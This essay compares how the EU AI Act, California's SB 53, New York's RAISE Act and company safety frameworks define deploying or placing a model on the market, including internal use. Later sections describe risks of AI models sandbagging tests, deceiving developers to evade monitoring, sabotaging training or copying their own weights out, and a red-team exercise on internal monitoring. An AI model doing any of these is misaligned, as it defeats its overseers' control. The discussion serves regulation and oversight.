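Section 3.1.2 of the guidelines gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. A developer can offer the model through a software library, an API or a cloud computing service. It can upload the model to a public repository for download, hand over a physical copy, or copy the model onto a customer's own servers. It can build the model into a web chatbot or a mobile app. It can also use the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

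None of the examples requires a minimum number of users or a public launch. A developer that installs its model on a single Danish insurer's servers has placed it on the market, and would also have deployed it under California's definition. In the chatbot and app examples, customers can use the model but never receive it. The first eight examples would also be deployment under California's definition, provided that the developer gives access for ordinary use. The ninth would not, because nobody outside the company can use the model.

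Under Article 3(9), a model is placed on the market only when it is first made available there, so adding a route later, such as an app six months after the API, is not a new placement. The first eight examples could be misread on this point because each describes a model that reaches the market "for the first time" by a particular route.

The guidelines also specify who the provider is, and therefore who owes the duties, in some common arrangements. When a developer uploads a model to somebody else's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider. A company that commissions a model from another company and markets it is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission allows exceptions.

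### Developers that keep out of Europe

A developer can become a provider in the EU through another company's actions. Suppose a developer in California supplies its model to a software firm in Toronto, which builds a legal assistant on it and puts the assistant on sale in Spain. The European Commission considers the model placed on the Union market from the day the assistant goes on sale, and the Californian developer is the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with anyone in Europe. The Toronto firm is the provider of the assistant and has whatever duties the Act attaches to that system.

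If the software firm were in Dublin, the developer would have placed its model on the market as soon as it gave the firm access, whether or not the legal assistant ever went on sale.

The developer can avoid the first outcome if it excludes the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use inside systems meant for the Union. The firm in Toronto then becomes the provider of the model as well as of the assistant. It would have to document training it didn't carry out and summarise data it has never seen. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the firm would also have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. These duties are so heavy that the firm would be wise to choose a different model, so in practice the exclusion works much like a ban on European use.

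The guidelines don't explain what makes an exclusion clear. A contract term that names the EU would surely be enough. The case is harder if a developer puts the same term in a public licence but posts the weights on a site where anyone in Europe can download them. The Blue Guide supports the developer, since a website's being accessible in the EU isn't enough to place a product on the market there. But the Commission's examples of doing so include uploading a model to a public repository for direct download on the Union market, and a term that the developer does nothing to enforce doesn't seem unequivocal. Blocking European downloads as well would be much safer.

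California's definition has no such exclusion. Under it, a developer deploys its model when it gives the Toronto firm access, wherever the product ends up, even if a contract term keeps the product out of California.

### Models inside a developer's own product

Many people use a general-purpose model only through a product from the company that trained it. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. The duties for models then apply in addition to any duties for the system.

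Someone who types into a chatbot is using the model, so even without this rule a developer would have only a weak argument that it had supplied the chatbot and kept the model to itself. The recital matters more where a developer puts a system into service only for its own staff, so the dispute about internal use depends largely on it.

A recital has less legal force than an article. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that a recital can help interpret a rule, and a line of later cases holding that it can't depart from the rule's text. The integration rule is probably consistent with these cases, since it only explains when a developer has supplied a model, which Article 3(10) leaves open.

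### Research and testing before that point

Three provisions keep early work on a model outside the Act, and they overlap.

Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market. Recital 97 describes a narrower exclusion, covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of these activities. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusions in both articles end once the developer places the model on the market.

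Article 2(6) has no such end date. It permanently exempts systems and models built and "put into service" solely for scientific research and development. (The wording is a drafting error, because under the Act's own definition only systems can be put into service.) Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, and he distinguishes the two by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research can run at full production scale. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model deliberately trained to misbehave for laboratory study, but not one that a company is developing to sell, so commercial developers have to rely on Article 2(8).

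The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Such a test doesn't count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the provider meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests under an authority's supervision. Article 60 covers high-risk systems, and its conditions include an approved test plan, participants' informed consent and a time limit, normally six months.

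All of this concerns systems. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the Act has no approved procedure for testing one in the real world. A developer that lets a few European companies use an unreleased model in their daily work therefore can't apply for a protected trial. It may not be able to rely on Article 2(8) either, although it could argue that the exception for real-world testing doesn't apply to models, since the definition covers only systems. Losing that argument wouldn't make the developer a provider, because the duties for models still depend on Articles 3(9) and 3(10). Under those articles, the test is whether the trial amounts to supplying the model for use in the course of a commercial activity. It probably does if the companies use the model for their own work, even if they pay nothing.

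Two more exclusions in the Blue Guide apply fairly well to AI models. Handing over a product for testing while it is still at the manufacturing stage isn't placing it on the market. Neither is showing it at a trade fair under controlled conditions, with expert operators and limited public contact, as long as a visible sign explains that the product isn't yet for sale or use. The second exclusion should cover a developer whose own staff demonstrate a new model on stage in Amsterdam, provided they display such a sign.

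### When the duties begin

Most duties of model providers apply once the models are on the market, but several start earlier, despite the general "once" in *Recital 97*.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission that a model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk threshold | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, possibly before training begins |
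| Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model's security, report serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | When the model meets the threshold, and then throughout its life |
| Appoint a representative in the Union | Providers established outside the EU | Before placing the model on the market |
| Follow a policy on EU copyright law | All providers | On paper at placement, in practice when collecting the training data |
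| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | All providers | At placement, with later updates |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | All providers | At placement, with later updates |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All providers | At placement |

Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from three of these duties: preparing technical documentation, giving information to other firms and appointing a representative. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or if the provider charges for access.

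The last duty in the table, publishing a summary of the training data, is the clearest example of one that starts on the day of placement. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the summary as due immediately when a provider places a new model on the market. The summary is also the only document in the table that the Act requires every provider to publish. A European reader on launch day therefore learns something about the training data but not necessarily anything about the risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, but not of their training data.

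**Notifying the Commission.** Because developers plan the computing for a large model long in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If training starts in January, the notice could be due in the first half of that month, perhaps half a year before anyone outside the company can use the model. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking the total and notify later if necessary. The notice gives the estimate to two significant digits, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the developer calculated it. Developers submit it through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission.

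A provider can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, for instance because its abilities are well below those of the most advanced models. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it. Planned safeguards don't support the argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can on its own initiative classify the model as posing a systemic risk, and can fine the provider.

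This early notice is hard to reconcile with the definitions. A company becomes a model's provider by developing it and placing it on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models still in development. Read literally, the definitions mean that in January there is no provider and no general-purpose model, so nobody owes a notice. But Article 52(1) requires notice when it becomes known that a model "will" meet the threshold, and on the literal reading that word would have almost no effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a workable compromise by describing the duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". On that view, the duty depends on the developer's plans. A developer with no plans to release the model in the EU owes nothing, but if it changes its mind after training, it should notify at once. A developer that hasn't decided would do well to notify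 anyway, because a notice takes little effort and failing to give one can lead to a fine.

The guidelines give two starting points for the duty to manage systemic risk. One passage says the provider's extra duties apply once the model meets the legal test for systemic risk, which for most models means passing 10^25 operations partway through training. Another says the provider must assess risks throughout the model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. The two points are weeks apart, and a developer that has notified in advance will presumably start assessing risks when the run begins. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice go further than the Act's text. According to Pistillo, they commit to continuing a model's development, as well as releasing it, only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

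The copyright policy has to include respect for authors and publishers who have reserved their rights against having their work copied for training. A developer can do that only while it is gathering the data. If it trains a model for American customers and decides a year later to sell in Europe, it can still write the policy but can't apply it to the training it has already done. The Commission makes an allowance for this only for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Freshfields reports that the Commission doesn't expect providers to retrain those models where that is impossible or disproportionate, as long as they disclose and justify the gap.

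### Placing on the market compared with deploying

| Element | "Deploy" in California and New York | "Placing on the market" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Above 10^26 training operations | General-purpose models, presumed above 10^23 operations |
| The act | Making the model available | Supplying it for distribution or use |
| Recipient | Any third party | Anyone on the Union market |
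| Place | None in the definition; New York's act separately requires a link to the state | The Union market, directly or inside another firm's product |
| Commerce | Irrelevant | Necessary, though the supply can be free |
| Opting out | Not possible once a third party has access | Possible by clearly excluding the EU |
| Outside testers | Exempt if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model | No express rule for access to models |

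The EU term is narrower than California's in where it applies and in requiring commercial activity. A developer that opens a frontier model only to a firm in Singapore has deployed it under California's definition, but hasn't placed it on the Union market unless the firm brings it there. A non-profit laboratory that lends its model once, free of charge, to a university in Leuven for coursework has also deployed it under California's definition. In the EU, it would have a fair chance of arguing that a single loan of this kind isn't a commercial activity, though each further loan would weaken the argument. But the EU term covers many more models. A company that trains a model with 10^24 operations and sells access in both California and the EU has duties only in the EU.

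The EU AI Act is least clear about outside testers. The two state laws exempt them explicitly, but under the EU Act a developer has to infer an answer from Article 2(8), Article 3(63) and the Blue Guide's statement about products still in manufacture. If a biosecurity firm in Berlin tests an unfinished model for two weeks and sends back a report, the developer clearly hasn't placed the model on the market, and the Commission is very unlikely to object. The answer is less clear once training is over, because a finished model doesn't much resemble a product still in manufacture, and lending it for free is a form of supply. The developer's best argument is then that the firm is providing a service to the developer rather than receiving a product from it.

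The reply fails if the testers also use the model for their own clients. In California such use needn't matter, provided that testing is the "primary" purpose. In the EU any such use could be enough to lose the exclusion, if Recital 97 is right that research and development must be the "sole" purpose. Article 3(63) doesn't contain that word, so a developer could argue for the looser reading on the principle that a recital can't narrow an article. That would be a reasonable argument in court but a poor basis for planning. A contract that forbids testers in the Union to use the model for anything except testing would avoid most of the problem.

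## How developers' own frameworks use the word deployment

In a company's safety framework, a model can count as deployed even if nobody outside the company has access to it, whereas under the California and New York laws a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use "deployment" for both their own use of a model and its release, usually adding an adjective such as "public", "external" or "internal" to show which they mean.

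Most of the frameworks don't define deployment itself, so qualifiers such as "internal" and "public" matter. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, attaches duties to "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" models but defines neither phrase. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives examples of the deployments it covers instead of a definition. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines internal deployment as models available only to Meta personnel, but doesn't define public deployment.

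Each company decides what the undefined words in its own framework mean, whereas a court can eventually settle the meaning of a word that a statute leaves undefined. Anthropic leaves judgment calls about interpretation to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model when that isn't clear.

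### Release outside the company

The main consequence of public deployment at Anthropic is that the company must publish an analysis. Every three to six months, it issues a Risk Report that describes what its models can do, what safeguards it has in place, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report must cover every model that is publicly deployed on the report's "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication.

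Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 31 March with a coverage date of 1 March. It could leave a model that went on sale on 10 March until the next report, perhaps as late as the end of September. But if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis when it deploys the model publicly.

Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so it seems fair to read "publicly deployed" the same way. On that reading, a model in an app that anyone can download is publicly deployed, while a model that a dozen chosen companies use under contract is neither public nor internal.

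Anthropic has no pass-or-fail test for public deployment. For each capability threshold it lists, it sets out its own plans and more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on the deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic commits to delaying deployment in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, it has a clear lead over its competitors but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched.

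OpenAI does more of its work before a release. Its framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Before a deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and reports the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group then either decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold or calls for deeper tests, which may involve outside experts.

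If the model has reached a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how that particular deployment could lead to severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent it. The group can then recommend the deployment, request more evidence, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, for example, is at the High threshold and needs strong safeguards against misuse before external deployment.

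OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally. The list sets no minimum number of customers, so a private sale to one bank should count. OpenAI doesn't use the statutory definition of "frontier model", which requires more than 10^26 training operations, so its framework can also cover a model below California's threshold. But OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, whereas SB 53's harm threshold is more than 50 people or a billion dollars.

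Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, addresses severe risks from the most powerful capabilities of frontier models, using thresholds called critical capability levels. Google DeepMind checks for these levels throughout a model's life, but the most important review comes before release. Announcing version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said that before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level, it reviews a safety case, which is a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. "Launch" suggests an event that the public would notice, so it describes a quiet trial with five customers less naturally than "external deployment" does.

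### New conditions for an old model

OpenAI defines a deployment as a model together with the conditions under which people use it, so one model can have several deployments. Its list of deployments includes any significant change to an existing model's deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding significant new features, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

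OpenAI's framework treats publishing a model's weights as a new deployment to assess, even if the company already sells access to the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can train away the model's refusals, and OpenAI can't monitor what people do with their copies. An earlier Safeguards Report that relied on these protections would be close to useless. The framework also recommends that testers fine-tune a model themselves if its weights are going to be public.

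The state laws usually wouldn't require a new transparency report when only access to a model changes, because the report is due for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. In the EU, a model is placed on the market only once. OpenAI's approach follows the risk more closely but leaves more to the company's judgment, since it has to decide when the old reports no longer apply.

OpenAI's framework is narrower than the state laws in one respect. Its general rule covers only deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks at that threshold aren't addressed by an existing Safeguards Report. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below the High threshold, models it fine-tunes or distils from that one ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

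### Internal deployment

A company's own staff are less likely than outsiders to use a model to plan an attack, but a model deployed internally may have access to sensitive systems. The main danger of internal deployment is often misalignment, meaning the model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The companies respond to different signs of it.

| Company | Which internally deployed models | What the company must do | When |
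|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models it judges to pose significantly greater risks, from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, than those it has already analysed | Publish a separate analysis, and cover the model in the next Risk Report | Within 30 days of that judgment, for the separate analysis |
| OpenAI | Significant agents that substantially advance the capability frontier | Test for dangerous abilities | Before deployment |
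| OpenAI | Models at the High threshold for cybersecurity | Put safeguards against misalignment in place | Before large-scale internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind | Models at advanced critical levels for machine learning research | Review a safety case | Before large-scale internal deployment |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both attach duties to large-scale internal deployment, but for different models. Google DeepMind would review a safety case before its staff widely used a model that is very good at AI research but mediocre at hacking. At the High threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI's table of safeguards requires only tighter security, although its framework lists a misalignment report as a possible response if the model can also act alone over long tasks. OpenAI would require misalignment safeguards for a model that is very good at hacking but weak at research, while Google DeepMind's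 announcement extends internal reviews only to models at its AI research capability levels.

OpenAI worries that a model good at hacking could bypass the sandboxes and monitoring it relies on to control every other risk. Google DeepMind says that models capable of research will likely become part of building and deploying AI. Both are sound reasons for the companies' choices, but it is hard to see why a company would act on only one of them. Anthropic's wording is broader because it refers to the risks themselves, not to one skill, and its Risk Reports must always cover a model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But for internal deployment, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis, not to complete a review before deploying the model.

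Anthropic's 30 days also start when it judges that an internal model poses the greater risk, not when staff start using the model. If engineers begin using a model in April and the company reaches that judgment in August, the analysis is due in September. In its next Risk Report, the company must review its decisions to deploy such models internally since the last report, including how it made them and whether they still look reasonable.

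Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's announcement gives a number for "large-scale". The term could refer to how many employees use the model, how many copies are running, or how much computing power they use. These measures can differ enormously, since five engineers can run ten thousand copies of an agent overnight. For misalignment, the number of copies and what they can access should matter more than the number of users, so a company that counted only users would miss the most worrying case, in which a few people run many copies with broad access.

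A company also has to distinguish internal deployment from research, because engineers run a model constantly while they build it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed-off computing environments called sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests alignment and closely monitors the model's behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

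The boundary between research and use is hard to apply when, for example, an engineer gets a half-trained model to fix a bug in its own training code, because the engineer is doing research and using the model for work at the same time. OpenAI has made its monitoring depend less on that boundary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained in August that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and on frontier runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it requires monitoring whenever the model runs with tools, whatever the purpose.

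OpenAI's framework also stops depending on deployment once a model reaches the Critical threshold. The company must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if it plans no release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at that threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach it. Over the summer, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also promised to revise the framework to combine the safeguards for training and deployment, but it was still applying the existing one to Astra in September.

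### OpenAI's framework for legal compliance

OpenAI also uses the word deployment in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk, so its scope depends on the legal computing thresholds.

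According to its introduction, OpenAI's framework applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 addresses a similar risk from internal use but doesn't call that use deployment.

A later passage uses "deployment" in California's sense, as something separate from internal use. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development and internal use" and may also deploy it. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI combined its own vocabulary with the statute's and didn't reconcile the two.

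The inconsistency makes it unclear when OpenAI has to run the suite of automated tests that the same document promises for covered models "before deployment". If deployment includes internal use, the tests have to come before staff start working with the model; otherwise, they can wait until just before release. For a model that engineers use from April and customers from July, that is a difference of three months. The Preparedness Framework is clearer, at least for significant agents, because its list expressly includes some that OpenAI deploys only internally.

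### The frameworks and the laws compared

The table compares what counts as deployment in the company frameworks with deploying under the two state laws and placing on the market under the EU AI Act. A company's duties under its own framework also depend on what the model can do, whereas a state transparency report is due for every new frontier model, even if the model is harmless.

| Element | Company frameworks | Laws | Which is broader | A release that only the broader side catches |
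|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the model | Outsiders or the company's own staff | States: a third party. EU: someone on the Union market, plus some internal processes | Companies | A powerful research agent that only the developer's engineers can use, which the states' definition misses |
| For what purpose | No written exclusion for development | States: not if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. EU: not for research and development before release | Companies | A model that works autonomously on improving itself, with an outside firm helping to develop it |
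| Money or commerce | Irrelevant | States: irrelevant. EU: a commercial activity, even if free | Companies and states | A charity's single free loan of its model to a hospital in Lyon, which the EU's term probably misses |
| Where | Anywhere | California: anywhere. New York: some link to the state. EU: the Union market | Companies and California | A model that a company develops and runs in Texas and sells only in Japan |
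| At what scale | Often "publicly" or "large-scale" | One recipient is enough | Laws | A private sale to one bank, which Anthropic's "publicly deployed" probably misses |

Meta defines a deployment as internal if only Meta personnel can use the model, whatever they do with it. The staff of a subsidiary such as WhatsApp would presumably count as Meta personnel, so giving them access to a new model would be internal deployment. Under the California and New York laws, it is unclear whether a sister company is a third party, so giving its staff the same access might require a public report.

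The term "personnel" may also be easier to apply to contractors than "third party". OpenAI counts employees and contractors as personnel in its rules on insider threats, and Meta may well do the same. But under Meta's definition, a model stops being internally deployed as soon as one outside tester gets access, though few people would call that a release. The state laws handle this case better because they exempt the tester's access and leave the developer's own use out of their definitions.

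The frameworks' procedures imply that outside testing is not deployment, so they don't need a written exclusion for it. OpenAI plans to have third parties, where available, evaluate some models and test their safeguards before deciding whether to deploy them. If giving those testers access were a deployment, OpenAI would need to finish the safeguards before the testers could help check them. So the companies and the states probably treat testing much the same way.

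California's definition and Anthropic's framework differ on development. Anthropic's Risk Reports must always cover the use of a model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In the table's example, California exempts the outside firm's access because the firm is helping to develop the model, but the same project would bring the model into Anthropic's next Risk Report. The difference makes sense because the state definition is about outsiders receiving a model, while Anthropic is worried about what the model itself might do during the work.

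Whether a model is supplied commercially makes almost no difference for the companies discussed here, because they act commercially in the EU's sense even when they give access for free. It would matter for a charity or university that adopted a company-style framework for its own models. If such an institution lent a model once to a hospital, that would be an external deployment under OpenAI's wording, but probably not a placing on the market under the EU AI Act.

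The companies' frameworks apply their general terms to a model regardless of the country where it is sold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires a risk assessment for a model sold only in Japan just as it does for one sold in New York. Of the three laws, only California's has the same geographic reach.

OpenAI assigns legal responsibility by region in its compliance framework. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is the named provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU.

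The laws cover smaller releases than Anthropic's term "public deployment" does. A private sale to one bank in Frankfurt would meet all three legal definitions if the model were large enough and had a link to New York. Under Anthropic's framework, the sale would hardly be a public deployment, though the company could choose to treat it as one. OpenAI's term "external" would cover the sale.

The word "large-scale" also narrows the companies' terms for internal deployment. Suppose ten employees use a new model to decide which European customers' accounts to close. The European Commission would treat the model as placed on the market, because the decisions affect people's rights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably not count this as a large-scale internal deployment, however many customers lose their accounts.

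## Use inside the company

Internal use is a company's use of a model it built, whether by its staff or by software agents working for them. California and New York don't treat it as deployment, but they attach some duties to it. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers it.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as internal deployment either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) defined it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization" (quoted in Pistillo). Under that definition, internal deployment ends when the first customer gets access, even though staff keep using the model, perhaps with fewer safety filters than customers get. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) therefore also counts staff use of a released model if the staff version is more capable, has wider access or has weaker filters.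 *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) drops the exclusivity requirement and bases its definition on whether the model does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure.

The state laws fit these wider definitions better. They refer to the internal use of a developer's frontier models and don't require that access be limited to the developer. If a company sells a model and also uses it to write the training code for its successor, the second use is still internal.

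### Separating internal use from training, testing and release

A company trains a model to change its weights, tests it to learn what it can do, and uses it internally for its output, such as working code or an analysed experiment. Release gives outsiders access to the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) similarly separates development from internal deployment. It treats a system as internally deployed once it performs tasks and generates value for the company that built it.

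These stages often overlap. Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use while it was still training the model, according to a system card that Pistillo quotes. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and in that time both used it internally and tested its safety. In such cases it helps to ask what the company would lose if it switched the model off for a week. If it would lose only information about the model, it is testing, but if its engineers would fall behind with their work, it is using the model.

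Anthropic set a clearer start date for internal use of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, by running a 24-hour review before staff could use it. The review included checks for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Neither California nor New York requires such a review.

### How far ahead internal models are

Pistillo cites an estimate from the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It estimates that in February and March the most advanced internal models were on average about two months ahead of the most advanced public ones. The lead varies between models. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April and gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

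A two-month lead matters more because companies don't run their internal models under the same restrictions as their products. Customers usually get a model that refuses some requests and has content filters and limited permissions. Staff may have a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and their agents may be able to read private code, launch training runs or use other AI systems. An agent that goes wrong with this access could sabotage the training of the next model or copy its own weights out of the company. Employees could also misuse the model.

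Outsiders rarely get to check how well a company guards against this. One exception was David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. The exercise shows that a developer can miss flaws in its own safeguards, though one exercise at one company doesn't show how common such flaws are.

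The gap between companies' internal and public models may also grow. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies could become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. Anthropic reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, so a company could have a strong incentive to keep such a model in-house.

### What California and New York require

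Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a transparency report for a model that only staff use, but under both laws a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover internal use. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, section 22757.12(a) requires the framework to address reviewing risk assessments and safeguards before the developer deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", and managing catastrophic risk from internal use. Section 1421 of the RAISE Act has the same two clauses.

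Neither state defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply they build it into their work or how far they rely on its output. The word appears only in the clause about reviewing assessments before a decision, so they overstate its role when they call it the threshold that triggers duties on internal use. The clause about managing risk and the duty to send summaries to the state have no such qualifier, so both cover occasional use by a dozen engineers. Without a definition, it is unclear when a company must stop and review its safeguards, but it has to manage the risk in any case.

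A company can define "deployment" in its own framework and would then have to comply with that definition, but it has little reason to choose a strict one. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could instead look at what a system does: whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Another option is a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run the model. A regulator could check that figure more easily, but the limit would miss a few agents with very dangerous permissions. Looking at what the system does seems better for this risk, even though the regulator would have to rely heavily on what the company reports.

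Large frontier developers must send the state confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, by default every three months. A developer in California can change the schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York the office that administers the law has to agree to the change, according to the New York State Assembly's text.

The statutes require a company to summarise any assessment it has made, but they don't specify what the summary must contain or how thorough the assessment must be. This is less than the reports on safeguards and remaining risks that Delaney and colleagues say the laws require. If a company's framework provides for one assessment a year, the company could argue that it has nothing to summarise in the other three quarters.

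Three months is also a long time compared with the lead METR found. Suppose a company sends its summaries on fixed dates 91 days apart and starts using a new model on a random day. If it announces the model six weeks later, as with Mythos Preview, the chance that a summary falls due in between is 42 in 91, or about 46%. If it waits two months, the chance is about two in three. If no summary falls due in that time, the state learns about the internal use after the public has heard of the model. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report within 14 days whenever a change undermines the company's previous argument that internal use is safe, with the quarterly report as a backstop. That would solve most of the timing problem, but neither law requires it.

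The public won't see these summaries in either state. In California, this is because of a late amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, including one that dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030. Each change is defensible on its own, since a detailed account of a company's internal safeguards could help someone evade them, but together they leave nobody outside the company with a duty to check the summaries against the evidence.

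New York's office may pass the internal-use summaries it receives to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's provision on sharing covers incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention internal-use summaries. From 2028, New York's annual public report can also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it protects trade secrets and security. Some general information about internal use could therefore become public.

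All frontier developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents. One type occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This type is especially relevant to internal use because, unlike all the others, it does not require actual harm. Frontier developers of any size are also forbidden to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, including models they have not deployed.

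### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The dispute over whether internal use alone can bring a model under the EU AI Act matters most for models that a company doesn't plan to release in the Union. If the company does plan to release a model with systemic risk there, its duties already cover the months of internal use before release. Pistillo separates those duties from the harder question of internal use alone.

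A developer that gives its Dublin staff an in-house AI system has arguably put it into service under the EU AI Act. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", and the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between systems for staff and systems for customers. The developer may also be a deployer in the Act's sense. Even if only staff outside the EU use the system, Article 2(1)(c) may apply when they send its output to colleagues in the EU.

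But this argument only brings in the rules for systems, most of which concern sensitive uses such as hiring. An assistant that writes training code probably has few duties under them. The duties on systemic risk fall on providers of models. Pistillo's main argument for applying them to internal use has four premises:

1. The models that leading companies use internally are usually general-purpose models.
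2. To do useful work, such a model needs additions such as an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system.
3. A company puts that system into service when it supplies it for its own use in the Union.
4. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

If all four premises are true, the duties for models apply. The first two are hard to dispute for a leading language model. Pistillo mentions exceptions to the first, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. On the second, even a basic chat window may be enough to turn a model into a system. The serious disagreement is about whether the recital can support the fourth premise.

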